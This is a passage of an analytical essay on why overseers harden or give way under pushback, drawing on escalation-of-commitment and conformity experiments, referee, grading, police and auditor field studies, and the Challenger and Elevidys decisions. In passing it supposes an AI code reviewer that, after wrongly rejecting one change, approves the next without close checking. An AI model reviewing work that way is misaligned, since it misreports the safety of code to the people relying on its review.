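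In Fox and Staw's simulation, participants played administrators whose policy later produced bad results. Fox and Staw varied how secure the administrator's job was and how much resistance the policy had met, and measured how much more the participant committed to it. Administrators who had insecure jobs and had faced strong resistance were the most likely to escalate. According to Rice, Fox and Staw concluded that people also persist to prove to others that they were right, which they called external justification.

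Suppose an examiner on a temporary contract fails a popular student against colleagues' advice, and a missing page then turns up that would have earned a pass. Raising the mark would mean conceding the argument to those colleagues when looking unreliable is especially risky for the examiner. Their earlier opposition makes the correction harder, even though it has no bearing on whether the student's work deserves a pass.

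In the simulation, the resistance was to the policy itself, and the bad results supported the opponents' objections. Administrators who kept the policy were therefore ignoring evidence. If the objectors have no evidence, the same reaction will keep a justified intervention in place, but only by accident. Fear of losing a job can therefore make an overseer cling to a decision, whereas the officials in Prendergast's complaint model give in because they fear a penalty.

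Simply being watched doesn't seem to make people persist in the same way. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (*Staying the Course*, 2021) had 1,589 people decide whether to continue with a failing project, and told some of them that another player would see their choice and might reward or punish it financially. Those who were observed continued about as often as those who chose in private. The observer had not opposed the project and could not threaten anyone's job, which may be why the result differs from Fox and Staw's. Dorison and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people have internalized how others would judge them and act accordingly even when alone.

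### Staw's 1981 model and the reward for consistency

In *The Escalation of Commitment to a Course of Action* (1981), Staw combined these influences in one model. People persist partly to justify what they did before, and partly because their culture admires leaders who are consistent. They also consider what continuing is likely to achieve. For this last part Staw drew on expectancy theory, which Rice gives as:

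Motivation = expectancy × instrumentality × valence

Expectancy is the probability that more effort will improve performance, instrumentality is the probability that better performance will bring the reward, and valence is the reward's value. Suppose a manager thinks that extra spending has a 60% chance of improving a product, that an improved product has a 50% chance of succeeding, and that success is worth $20 million. Multiplying the three gives $6 million, so spending another $8 million would be a mistake. But if the manager blames the product's troubles on a strike that is now over and raises the 60% to 90%, the expected return rises to $9 million and the spending looks sensible.

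If a setback had an outside cause that is unlikely to recur, that is a fair reason to continue. Staw expected people who want to justify an earlier decision to look for such causes and filter out the others. Asking an overseer to calculate the harms and benefits of keeping an intervention won't remove this bias, because it affects the probabilities used in the calculation.

Only one influence in the model, the expected future results, is a good reason for an overseer to stand firm. Acting on the other two can still be in the overseer's own interest. Rice reports Staw's argument that people consider administrators who persist through bad news more effective than those who try things and change course. Observers give persistence that ends in success more credit than persistence and success would earn separately.

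Recent experiments confirm that observers reward persistence even before the outcome is known. In the first experiment by Dorison and colleagues, 429 people read about a chief executive who had finished 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive completed the inferior product, and others that the executive cut the company's losses by abandoning it. Readers rated the executive who completed the product higher on integrity and benevolence, but the difference in ability ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

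In a second experiment, 602 observers could send part of a bonus to the person who had supposedly made the choice. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the recipient could return some of it. Observers sent 60% of their money to people who had persisted and 47% to people who had stopped. Their trust was slightly justified: in a later experiment, people who persisted returned 35% of the money, compared with 31% for those who stopped.

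Umphres (2020) found that observers also rated people who persisted as more competent, warm and confident, but only when those people had already invested in the project. When there was no earlier investment, observers gave higher ratings to those who declined to spend. Observers seem to value sticking with what one has started. If they judge overseers in the same way, an overseer who withdraws a mistaken penalty will lose some trust. Dorison and colleagues therefore recommend changing the organisation as well as training the individual, so that people earn trust by openly weighing costs and benefits at decision points.

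### What has reduced escalation

Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of getting people to abandon a losing course of action. People persisted less when they had set a minimum target in advance and agreed to change course if they missed it. Judging people on how they reached a decision rather than on how it turned out also reduced persistence, as did making failure less threatening to them.

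The finding on judging people by process has not held up well. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) repeated the original experiment as closely as they could, then ran a larger one with stronger accountability. Neither process nor outcome accountability had any effect in either experiment. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* argues that judging people by process works by making them search for information more evenly, which takes time, so a short experiment might miss the benefit. For now, a superior shouldn't count on judging examiners by process to make them readier to correct a mark.

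Minimum targets, which those replications did not test, are the easiest of these remedies to adapt to an intervention. A reviewer who rejects the order-lookup change could write down at once what would overturn the rejection, such as a digits-only filter and a passing test. It is then harder for the reviewer to demand more when the programmer produces the filter. The reviewer can also point to the note if the programmer only complains. A target could therefore help against both errors, although Simonson and Staw tested it only against persistence in a losing investment.

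Another remedy is to have somebody else make the later decision. Much of the support for it came from students in controlled settings, so Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, tested it in a working organisation. Separating responsibility for the first and later decisions reduced escalation under some conditions, but reducing the risk that the project would fail did not. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, ran two experiments based on Staw's design, with mixed results.

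The preference experiments suggest why assigning a new reviewer may not produce a fresh decision. A second reviewer who already agrees with the first will persist about as much as the first would have. Newcomers may also feel bound by other people's investment. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to go on eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. An institution that wants a fresh decision could have the new reviewer form a view from the code and the objection before seeing the first verdict.

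The wording of the choice matters too. In four experiments, Feldman and Wong found that people who receive bad news want to take some kind of action. People escalated 0.37 standard deviations more when the researchers described continuing as action and withdrawing as inaction than when they described them the other way round. A form that asks an examiner to "confirm the fail" or let it lapse might therefore produce more confirmed fails than one that asks the examiner to "lift the fail" or leave it alone. Neither wording adds any evidence, so rewording the form to make mistaken fails easier to lift would probably make deserved ones easier to lift as well.

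All these tests put people in a losing position and counted letting go as an improvement. A remedy that made people abandon everything sooner, including sound decisions, would have scored just as well. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that past research has mostly studied escalation, and describes leaving a successful course too early as the opposite error.

### Yielding to a unanimous group

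Other experiments show people giving way when they should not. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated a participant among six to eight people who were secretly working for him. Each person looked at a line and said aloud which of three others had the same length. On some rounds Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. The 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of those rounds, although the right answer was in plain view. The average in a later review of 44 close replications was 25%.

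In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland with five confederates and 202 usable participants, most of them students. Participants almost never erred when the group was right. When the group was wrong, they erred 33% of the time on average, and between 10% and 47% depending on the round. Other participants, who received one Swiss franc for each correct answer, erred 25% of the time.

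The payment helps show why participants went along with the group. Someone who had come to believe the group was right would have given the wrong answer with or without the franc, so participants who answered correctly only when paid must have seen the correct answer and been willing to say something else when no money was at stake. The remaining errors are harder to interpret. Some of those participants may have minded standing out more than losing a franc, while others may have reasoned that five people with normal eyesight were unlikely to all be wrong. That reasoning is sensible for someone who doesn't know that the five are following a script.

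Higher stakes may make people rely on others more when the task is hard. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which two confederates gave wrong answers as 90 participants tried to identify people they had seen. The chance to win $20 roughly halved conformity on the easy version, to 15%, but increased it on the difficult one. So an overseer who cares about being right may hold firm against others when the case is clear but defer to them when it is doubtful.

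Many interventions depend on judgments that people can reasonably dispute, such as whether a post is abusive. Franzen and Mader also tested questions of opinion, asking participants whether various groups in Switzerland should have more power or freedom. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when they said no. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Scores for intelligence, self-esteem and the need for approval did not reliably predict who conformed on the line task, so they would be little help to an institution trying to recruit overseers who resist pressure.

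How an objection is delivered may matter as much as its content. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) asked 58 people about a local political issue. Some then read information that contradicted their view, and 8% of them changed it. Others discussed the issue face to face with a group for 30 to 45 minutes, and 38% of them changed their view. The sample was small, and good arguments may have changed minds in the discussions as well as social pressure. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an overseer may respond differently to the same objection in a meeting than on paper.

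### When people harden and when they yield

The timing of the pressure may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. Asch's participants heard the group before they had said anything, so they had no answer of their own to defend. Fox and Staw's administrators had already adopted a policy and overcome resistance to it. People seem more likely to give in to pressure while they are still deciding than after they have acted, when they may become more committed to their choice, especially if they still prefer it and their job depends on it. But none of these experiments varied only the timing, and the tasks differed in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

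If it is correct, an institution faces a trade-off over when an overseer should hear from the people affected. An examiner who talks to the student before settling on a mark may be too easily swayed, but one who announces the mark first has a position to defend when the student arrives with a missing page. Writing down a provisional mark and the reasons for it before the conversation, but announcing nothing until afterwards, might reduce both problems. None of these experiments tested that approach.

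The pressure in these experiments also differs from backlash. In Staw's task, participants receive bad financial results, which are evidence, and nobody is angry. In Asch's, the group disagrees calmly and loses nothing if the participant stands firm, whereas a programmer whose release is late has lost something and wants it back. None of these experiments measured how many people withdrew a justified intervention after facing anger from those it affected.

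Staw's measure also cannot show whether a particular participant made a mistake. A struggling division may need money more than a thriving one, so $13 million could be a sensible investment. The experiment shows only that the sum depended on who had made the first choice. To measure capitulation and entrenchment together, an experimenter would need cases with known answers, including both right and wrong first decisions. The anger and evidence in the objections would also have to vary independently, so that polite and furious objectors alike sometimes had proof.

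## Field studies of referees, graders, police and auditors

Football referees face angry crowds who have something to lose, a pressure the laboratory experiments left out. A referee intervenes by showing a yellow card, a formal caution for a foul, time-wasting or dissent, and a second one sends the player off. In Germany's Bundesliga, about nine in ten spectators support the home team, so a card for a home player angers far more people than a card for a visitor. If that anger sways referees, home teams will get fewer cards than their play deserves.

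Card counts alone can't show this, because home teams get fewer cards but may also commit fewer fouls. Ideally, a researcher would randomly assign the same teams to play in full or empty stadiums. The Covid-19 pandemic came close to creating those conditions. Most leagues stopped in March 2020, and those that resumed played mainly without spectators, with the same clubs, grounds and referees as before. Economists call this a natural experiment, because an outside event changes the condition they want to study.

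### Referees in empty stadiums

*Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions* (Bryson, Dolton and colleagues, 2021) compared 6,481 football matches from one season in 17 countries, 1,498 of them played behind closed doors. The researchers adjusted for the teams, the referee and the normal variation in crowd size. Without a crowd, referees showed fewer yellow cards to away teams, and the difference in yellow cards between home and away teams shrank by about a third of a card per match. Final scores did not change detectably, so the researchers think the referees, not the players, behaved differently.

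Leitner and Richlan (2021), in *No Fans–No Pressure*, looked at the reasons for each card in 1,286 matches from eight European leagues. Half were played with few or no fans in 2020, and half came from the same rounds a year earlier. In the 2020 matches, yellow cards for fouls rose by 26.2% for home teams and 2.8% for away teams. Home teams committed only 3.7% more fouls, so referees were booking a larger share of them. The increase appeared whether the home team was winning, losing or drawing, which makes it unlikely that home players were simply fouling more because they were behind. For both sides, cards for criticising the referee rose and cards for unsporting behaviour fell by more than half.

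The two studies disagree about whose cards changed. Bryson and colleagues' results suggest that crowds push referees into punishing visitors who don't deserve it, while Leitner and Richlan's suggest that crowds stop referees from punishing home players who do. The disagreement comes partly from what they counted. Bryson and colleagues counted yellow cards of every kind. When Leitner and Richlan did the same, the home total rose by 11.7% and the away total fell by 5.5%, but either change could have been due to chance.

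During the pandemic, leagues also changed their rules on substitutes, and players may have avoided close contact. *Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias*, by Reade, Schreyer and Singleton, avoids these problems by studying 160 closed matches from 2002 to early 2020, before leagues restarted in the pandemic. In most cases, the authorities had barred fans as punishment for violence, racist abuse or corruption. Away teams received more than a third of a card less in these matches than in over 33,000 ordinary ones, while home teams' cards and the amount of foul play stayed about the same. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks had already studied 21 of the closed matches, played in Italy in 2006/07, and found broadly similar results.

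One-off closures are an imperfect test, since a referee may behave oddly in an empty stadium just because it is unfamiliar. That effect should fade with practice, but over the long run of closed matches in 2020, Bryson and colleagues found no sign that results changed as referees and teams got used to the silence.

Players may have tackled differently in matches without a crowd. Leitner and Richlan describe an experiment by Nevill and colleagues that removed this difference by showing referees the same recorded tackles, either with crowd noise or in silence. The referees who heard the crowd gave 15.5% fewer fouls against the home team and were less certain of their decisions.

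All these researchers counted the cards that referees showed, and none measured how often a referee took one back, so they studied bias in new decisions rather than reversals of old ones. A referee who ignores a foul because the crowd is roaring has made a bad decision but has not capitulated, because there was no intervention to withdraw. That referee is more like the participants in Asch's experiments, who heard the group before they answered, than like a reviewer whose rejection a programmer disputes.

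### Clear errors and judgement calls

Crowds do not seem to influence every kind of decision. In *Judging Under Public Pressure*, Cohen, Neeman and Auferoth (2021) separated decisions that a television replay can prove wrong, such as disallowing a valid goal, from yellow cards, about which reasonable people may disagree. They studied the top two German divisions over about a decade. They identified errors from a website where a panel of supporters of different clubs votes on disputed goals and penalties. The panel records only errors that affected the score.

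The table shows averages per match, with a red card counted as two yellows. In the last row, most matches had no spectators and a few had small crowds.

| Conditions | Matches | Errors against away team | Errors against home team | Cards for away team | Cards for home team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, no video referee | 4,274 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| Crowd and video referee | 1,062 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 2.06 | 1.73 |
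| Video referee, no crowd | 395 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 2.23 | 2.17 |

Referees' clear errors hurt both sides about equally, with or without a crowd. In front of a crowd, home teams received roughly 20% fewer cards than away teams, and that gap almost vanished in matches without fans. Leitner and Richlan found that it closed mainly because home teams got more cards.

Cohen and colleagues think the difference comes from referees' concern for their reputations. An official observer attends every Bundesliga match and rates the referee, partly on the courage to make unpopular decisions. If a referee awards a false goal to please the crowd, the replay will expose it within seconds, but a referee can defend letting a foul go without a card. In Baron's eyewitness experiment, people who cared about being right similarly resisted the group on easy questions and followed it on hard ones.

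If this explanation is right, overseers are most likely to yield where nobody can prove them wrong. Rejecting the order-lookup code is like ruling on a goal, because anyone can run the attack and see whether it works, while marking an essay is more like giving a yellow card. Video review did not help with yellow cards because the rules don't let the video referee check them. It reduced the errors that affected both teams equally but left the crowd's influence unchanged.

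Cohen and colleagues also looked at what referees did after a clear error against the home team. They compared the cards before and after the error with those in the two halves of error-free matches, scaling everything to 45 minutes. After the error, the balance of cards moved about 0.3 of a card further towards the home team than in an ordinary second half. They found no matching shift after errors against the away team in the period before video referees. The shift appeared only in matches that mattered to at least one team, and only when the score was level at the time of the error.

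Part of the estimated shift is a return to the usual pattern, because home teams in these matches had been getting almost as many cards as visitors before the error. The home team's advantage after the error is about 0.15 of a card larger than in ordinary second halves.

A peer reviewer suggested another explanation. A home team that has wrongly fallen behind will attack more, so the visitors have to defend more and collect more cards. Cohen and colleagues reply that this should also happen in empty stadiums, where they saw no such shift. But only 64 of the matches without crowds contained a recorded error, which is too few to rule out an effect as large as the one they found with crowds, so the reviewer's explanation could still be correct.

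If referees do make up for their errors in this way, they are taking a third option besides keeping a decision or reversing it. They can't restore a disallowed goal after play has moved on, so they favour the home team in later decisions, which disadvantages visiting players who had no part in the mistake. A code reviewer would be doing the same if it learned that it had wrongly rejected one change and then approved the programmer's next one without looking closely. Evidence of a mistake is a reason to correct it, but has no bearing on whether the next change is safe.

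Referees did not go as far as making a second clear error to compensate for the first. Before video referees, an error against the home team was followed by another error in 124 matches. The second error went against the away team 67 times and the home team 57 times, a difference chance could easily produce.

### Loud crowds or powerful clubs

Békés, Borza and Fleck, in *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure*, doubt that crowds cause referees' bias. They argue that cards are a poor measure because they depend on the players' behavior as well as the referee's. They instead measured stoppage time, the minutes a referee adds at the end of a match to make up for interruptions. More stoppage time helps the losing team by giving it longer to score.

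One study covered 6,667 matches from five leading European leagues in which one goal separated the teams after 90 minutes. Referees added about 13 seconds more stoppage time when the home team was losing than when it was winning, after adjusting for the time the ball had been out of play. The difference was almost the same in empty stadiums. That estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval includes a reduction of as much as 11 seconds, but the bias is unlikely to have disappeared.

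The bias was about 23 seconds when the host club finished in the top six of its league and 11 seconds for other hosts. It was about 30 seconds when the top club hosted the bottom one, and there was none when the bottom club hosted the top one. Békés and colleagues suggest several reasons. The host club's staff look after the referee on match day, famous players and managers argue with referees face to face, and the press makes much more of a mistake that hurts a big club. The researchers did not observe this persuasion directly. They checked whether referees who favoured home teams more went on to get more work in the prestigious European competitions, and found no sign that they did.

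Successful clubs also have bigger crowds, so Békés and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers mistook the club's influence for that of its fans. This is a good objection to studies that compared large crowds with small ones. It is less convincing against the studies of empty stadiums, because the gap in cards narrowed even though powerful clubs still had their staff and famous players. It also can't explain why referees who watched the same recorded tackles judged them differently with the sound on.

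Both effects may be real. Crowd noise could influence a referee's instant judgement of a tackle, while a powerful host could influence how much time the referee adds at the end of the match. If so, shielding overseers from public anger would still leave them exposed to pressure from the people they deal with in person.

### Students who ask for a higher grade

Unlike a missing yellow card, a changed grade reverses an earlier decision. Li and Zafar (2020), in *Ask and You Shall Receive*, examined 1.34 million grades from Colorado State University from 2010 to 2016. Instructors changed fewer than one in two hundred, and about 95% of the changes were increases. They raised 0.479% of men's grades and 0.404% of women's, so men were 18.6% more likely to receive a favourable change. The gap stayed about the same when Li and Zafar compared students with similar grades in the same department.

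The university's records don't include requests that failed, so Li and Zafar also surveyed 154 instructors and 1,295 students. About 40% of students of each sex had asked for a higher mark at some point, but men had asked in more courses. The students reported these success rates:

| Type of request | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mark for a test or assignment during the term | 65% | 60% |
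| Higher final grade at the end of the term | 32% | 31% |

Instructors recalled lower success rates, of 33% for men and 37% for women during the term and about 17% or 18% for both at the end. The students described at most three courses each, which may have left out many failed requests. In both the students' and the instructors' reports, men and women succeeded about equally often at the end of the term, so men probably received more increases because they asked more often. Students reported that asking about a final grade lowered it only 6% of the time for men and 3% for women.

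These figures don't show whether the instructors were correcting errors or rewarding persistence. Instructors had to give a reason for each change, and they labelled 26% as entry errors, 59% as corrections and 15% as recalculations. Nobody verified these labels, so an instructor who gave in to a persistent student could have chosen any of them. Nearly all the changes were increases, but this could happen even if instructors only corrected real errors, because a student whose grade is too high has no reason to report it.

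Instructors raised 1.49% of D grades, compared with 0.44% of all grades. They may have been responding to students' needs, since some departments require at least a C for a course to count towards a degree. But a student who needs a C also has the most reason to search for a marking error. The instructors' answers are just as ambiguous. Weighted by class size, 51% said that men asked more aggressively at the end of the term, and 11% said that women did. If aggression worked, men should have succeeded more often than women, unless their requests were also weaker.

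Li and Zafar then ran an experiment to find out why men ask more. Students took a 20-question quiz, and a computer marked three of their answers unreliably, more often to their disadvantage than to their benefit. They could request a regrade at various prices. Among the 516 students in the final sample, men and women were equally willing to ask when a regrade was free, but 47% of men and 36% of women were willing to pay for one. Men's extra requests left them better off when the price was low and worse off when it was high. A regrade always revealed the true score, so nobody could gain by pestering the marker. The experiment is therefore a good test of who asks, but it doesn't measure how instructors respond.

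Li and Zafar assume that men's and women's papers contain equally many marking errors. If that is true and the grade increases were corrections, some women kept grades that were too low because they didn't ask. If the increases rewarded persistence, instructors gave in to pressure. A university could find out which happened by having a second examiner mark a sample of papers without seeing the first mark or knowing who had asked. The sample would have to include papers that nobody disputed.

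### Police officers who stop intervening

In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) studied how Los Angeles police officers responded when their department changed how it handled complaints against them. In 1997 the public learned of illegal acts by an anti-gang squad, which became known as the Rampart scandal. From 1998 the department investigated every complaint against an officer. By 2000 there were three times as many complaints as in 1997, and far more officers were suspended, resigned or lost their jobs. A backlog of complaints then built up, and in November 2002 the department began letting commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. It did not publicise the change.

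Prendergast measured arrests per crime. The rate fell by 40% from 1998 to 2002 and returned to its original level by 2006. For a category of more serious crimes, it fell by 29% and recovered about half of the loss. The rate for drug arrests, which often depend on an officer noticing something and choosing to act, fell by 44% before recovering. Officers called this practice of holding back "drive and wave".

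A change in crime in Los Angeles probably does not explain the fall in arrests, because the neighbouring Sheriff's Department showed no similar swing, even at nine stations surrounded by areas that the Los Angeles police patrolled. Other agencies working inside the city, such as the FBI and the California Highway Patrol, did not show one either.

The scandal might also have made the public less willing to help the police. That could explain some of the fall, but it would not explain the recovery well, because people did not know that the complaints procedure had changed. A third possibility is the agreement with the Department of Justice that took effect in June 2001 and required officers to document more of their work. But arrests had been falling for about three years by then, and they recovered while the agreement was in force. William Bratton, who became police chief in October 2002,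 may have contributed to the recovery, but his arrival can't explain the fall, which began four years earlier.

Complaints therefore look like the best explanation for most of the pattern. The 2002 change did more than screen out weak complaints. Officers also became less likely to face discipline when an investigation found against them, so the recovery in arrests doesn't show that filtering out frivolous complaints would have been enough.

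A fall in arrests is not necessarily a loss, because some of the missing arrests may have been ones officers should not have made, or could have made only with excessive force. After the department loosened its oversight, street stops rose by 70% and the use of force per crime by 35%. The stricter system may have both prevented misconduct and discouraged justified arrests.

The withdrawal may also have increased homicides. In the Los Angeles police's area, homicides rose by 49% from 1998 to 2002, then fell by 30% over the next three years. In the sheriff's area, they were flat until 2002 and then rose. Prendergast concludes that the complaints policy probably affected homicides, but warns that the two areas had followed different trends beforehand.

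Prendergast blames an imbalance rather than oversight itself. Suspects could complain about what an officer did, but victims had little power to complain about what an officer failed to do. Prendergast's earlier model of officials has the same imbalance. Prendergast suggests giving victims more say whenever suspects get more.

An investigation of a whole department can have the same effect as an individual complaint. Campbell found that officers cut their weekly stops by 24% in response to an investigation of their department, after separating out the effects of public outrage over the events that led to it. In both cases officers avoided new interventions, as referees do in front of a home crowd. Neither result shows how often complaints led officers to abandon justified arrests they had already made.

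### Auditors whom the polluter no longer pays

Prendergast had to rule out rival explanations one by one because the change in Los Angeles affected the whole department at once. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead used a randomised trial, in which chance decides who comes under the new rules. They spent two years studying environmental audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

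Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. An auditor who reported a violation could lose the client, so the plant didn't need to argue or complain. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher.

The trial changed the auditors' incentives at some of the plants. These auditors were randomly assigned to plants, paid from a central source, and had their work re-checked. They then reported more truthfully, and the share of plants falsely reported as compliant fell sharply. The plants also reduced their pollution.

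The trial changed what auditors stood to gain or lose from an accurate report, and did not depend on finding braver or more honest auditors. This suggests that when overseers keep giving in, their institution should look at who hires and pays them before concluding that they lack character. An AI code reviewer is in a similar position to auditors under the old system if programmers can replace it with a more lenient product whenever they dislike its findings.

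The three changes were introduced together, so their individual contributions can't be separated in the overall result. Each addresses a different weakness. Random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, and central payment means the auditor loses nothing by reporting bad news. Re-checking makes a false report risky, and it can also catch errors that no plant would complain about, such as an auditor wrongly passing it.

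Auditors who no longer depend on a plant might also be slower to listen when the plant is right. If a plant shows that an auditor's instrument was faulty and asks for a new reading, the auditor no longer has a commercial reason to agree. Re-checks can protect the plant as well, provided that inspectors also repeat some of the readings that put plants over the limit.

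## Four recorded decisions that met a backlash

Official inquiries and public announcements sometimes show what an overseer knew or what the objectors argued. Field studies can cover thousands of decisions but seldom include these details. In three of the four cases below, the overseer reversed all or part of a decision within ten days. In the fourth, officials held firm for years.

### The Challenger launch

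The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to failed seals in a joint of the right booster rocket. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold. Their managers reversed the recommendation after NASA objected.

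Each joint had two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, which had to seal it within a fraction of a second of ignition. The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers later found jet-black soot between them, a sign that hot gas had got past the first ring. The engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rings and slow the seal. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get the data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the conclusion that the shuttle should not fly with the rings below 53°F.

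The objections came from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster project, and some concerned the seals. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Lawrence Mulloy, the project manager, cited two tests in which a ring had worked at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, argued that the second ring would seal if the first one leaked.

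Other remarks contained no information about the seals. Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that the rule might delay the flight until April. He later testified that he didn't think the people in Utah, where Thiokol's engineers were, had heard the remark about April.

The leak at 75°F deserved an answer because it showed that a warm joint could leak, but it did not show that cold was harmless. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more soot. Comparing two flights that had both leaked could not settle the matter. The presidential commission later included the flights with no damage and found signs of heat damage to the rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Anyone with the flight records could have made that comparison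 before the launch.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, recalled that only in that discussion did it come across clearly that rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them. This was evidence of how much damage a ring could tolerate, but it did not show how fast a cold ring would move into place. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their case again with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol recommended launching.

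Lund's testimony to the presidential commission helps explain why he changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening its staff tried instead to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. "The roles kind of switched," Lund said, and he didn't notice until days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that no one could have proved that all the joints would fail, because five of them held.

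The change in the burden of proof mattered because both sides agreed that the data were inconclusive. Inconclusive data mean waiting if the contractor has to show that a launch is safe, but flying if it has to show that the launch is dangerous. The consequences favoured waiting, since keeping a mistaken recommendation would have delayed a flight, while dropping a correct one put seven lives at risk. When the consequences are that unequal, the threshold for reversing an intervention should be very high.

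Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure NASA had applied. Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol was in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors paid by the polluting plants. But Hardy had also said he would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection, so Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its first answer.

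The reversal also hid the disagreement from people who might have acted on it. Marshall's director heard at about five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and then resolved it. The senior officials responsible for the launch heard nothing about it. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that they would not have launched if they had known about the 53°F limit. An overseer that drops an objection can at least report that some of its own experts still hold it.

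Another dispute that morning, over ice on the launch tower, ended differently. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that launching was safe. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter. Rockwell did not dispute that calculation, but nobody could predict where the engines would throw ice that had already landed. Rockwell never plainly asked NASA to stop the launch, and the commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous.

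The ice played no part in the accident, but the commission still called the decision to launch questionable, partly because NASA again seemed to require proof that flying was unsafe. The commission was right to judge the decision this way, because the fact that the ice turned out to be harmless does not make NASA's reasoning sound.

### Elevidys

Elevidys is a one-dose gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that mostly affects boys and gradually destroys muscle. By June 2025, two boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving it, and its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, had stopped shipping it for patients who couldn't walk. A third patient, a 51-year-old man with a different muscular dystrophy, then died of liver failure after taking an experimental Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus to deliver its gene.

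On 18 July the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, including those for patients who could walk. Sarepta refused, arguing that its data showed no new or changed safety signal in that group (CGTLive, 2025). It also pointed out that the third patient had received a different product, with a different dose and manufacturing process (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, *ELEVIDYS Update*, 2025). Three days later Sarepta agreed to a temporary pause, telling families in a letter that this would give it time to answer the agency's questions (Sarepta, 2025).

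Sarepta's argument was reasonable, and the FDA could check it against safety reports it already had. All three deaths were among people who couldn't walk, and Sarepta had already stopped supplying Elevidys to that group, so the request affected only patients among whom nobody had yet linked a death to the drug. But those patients were receiving the same therapy, the possible harm was fatal, and the FDA was still investigating. A short pause was defensible as a precaution, although the evidence for it was weaker than for stopping treatment in patients who couldn't walk. The FDA drew that distinction on 18 July, when it told Sarepta to restrict the approved use to patients who could walk.

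The backlash mixed several kinds of objection. News India Times' *What the ouster of a top FDA regulator shows about Trump world*, a syndicated Washington Post analysis, describes families writing to the FDA and copying their representatives in Congress. Senator Ron Johnson told the head of the FDA that these families understood the risks and were willing to take them. The activist Laura Loomer attacked Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of gene therapies, for praising Democratic politicians and criticising President Trump.

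Loomer's complaint had no bearing on the drug. The families' willingness to accept the risk doesn't show that the drug is safe either, but it is relevant to the decision. Duchenne worsens with time, so a boy who waits for treatment may lose strength he won't get back. A regulator should count that loss against keeping a pause. For the threshold calculation, the families gave the FDA information about the harm a mistaken intervention would do, but none about the probability that this one was mistaken.

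New medical evidence also arrived, but it concerned a fourth death. On 25 July the public learned that an eight-year-old boy in Brazil had died after taking Elevidys, a death Sarepta had reported to the FDA's database in June. Three days later the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk. BioSpace's *FDA Does 180 on Sarepta, Freeing DMD Gene Therapy for Ambulatory Patients* reports that the agency agreed with Sarepta and the Brazilian authorities that the therapy itself had not caused the boy's death. The likely cause was influenza, made worse by a suppressed immune system.

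This finding removed a possible reason to prolong the pause, but it could not address the reasons the FDA had given for requesting one. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* points out that the announcement did not address the three earlier deaths. The agency may have had more evidence than it published. *Sarepta to Resume Shipping Elevidys For Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (Myshko, 2025) reports that the FDA's review covered the safety data on patients who could walk, including the Brazilian case. Such a review could have justified lifting the pause, but the FDA published almost no details of it.

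The FDA also said in the announcement that it would "continue to listen to and respond to" the patient community. The Associated Press' *Controversial FDA vaccine chief departs agency after less than 3 months* (2025) says only that shipments resumed "following vocal pushback from families", not whether the pushback was the cause. But Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group, told Inside Health Policy (*Prasad Leaves FDA After Sarepta Furor, Conservative Backlash*) that pushback from outside the agency had overturned a decision that Prasad strongly believed was based on science.

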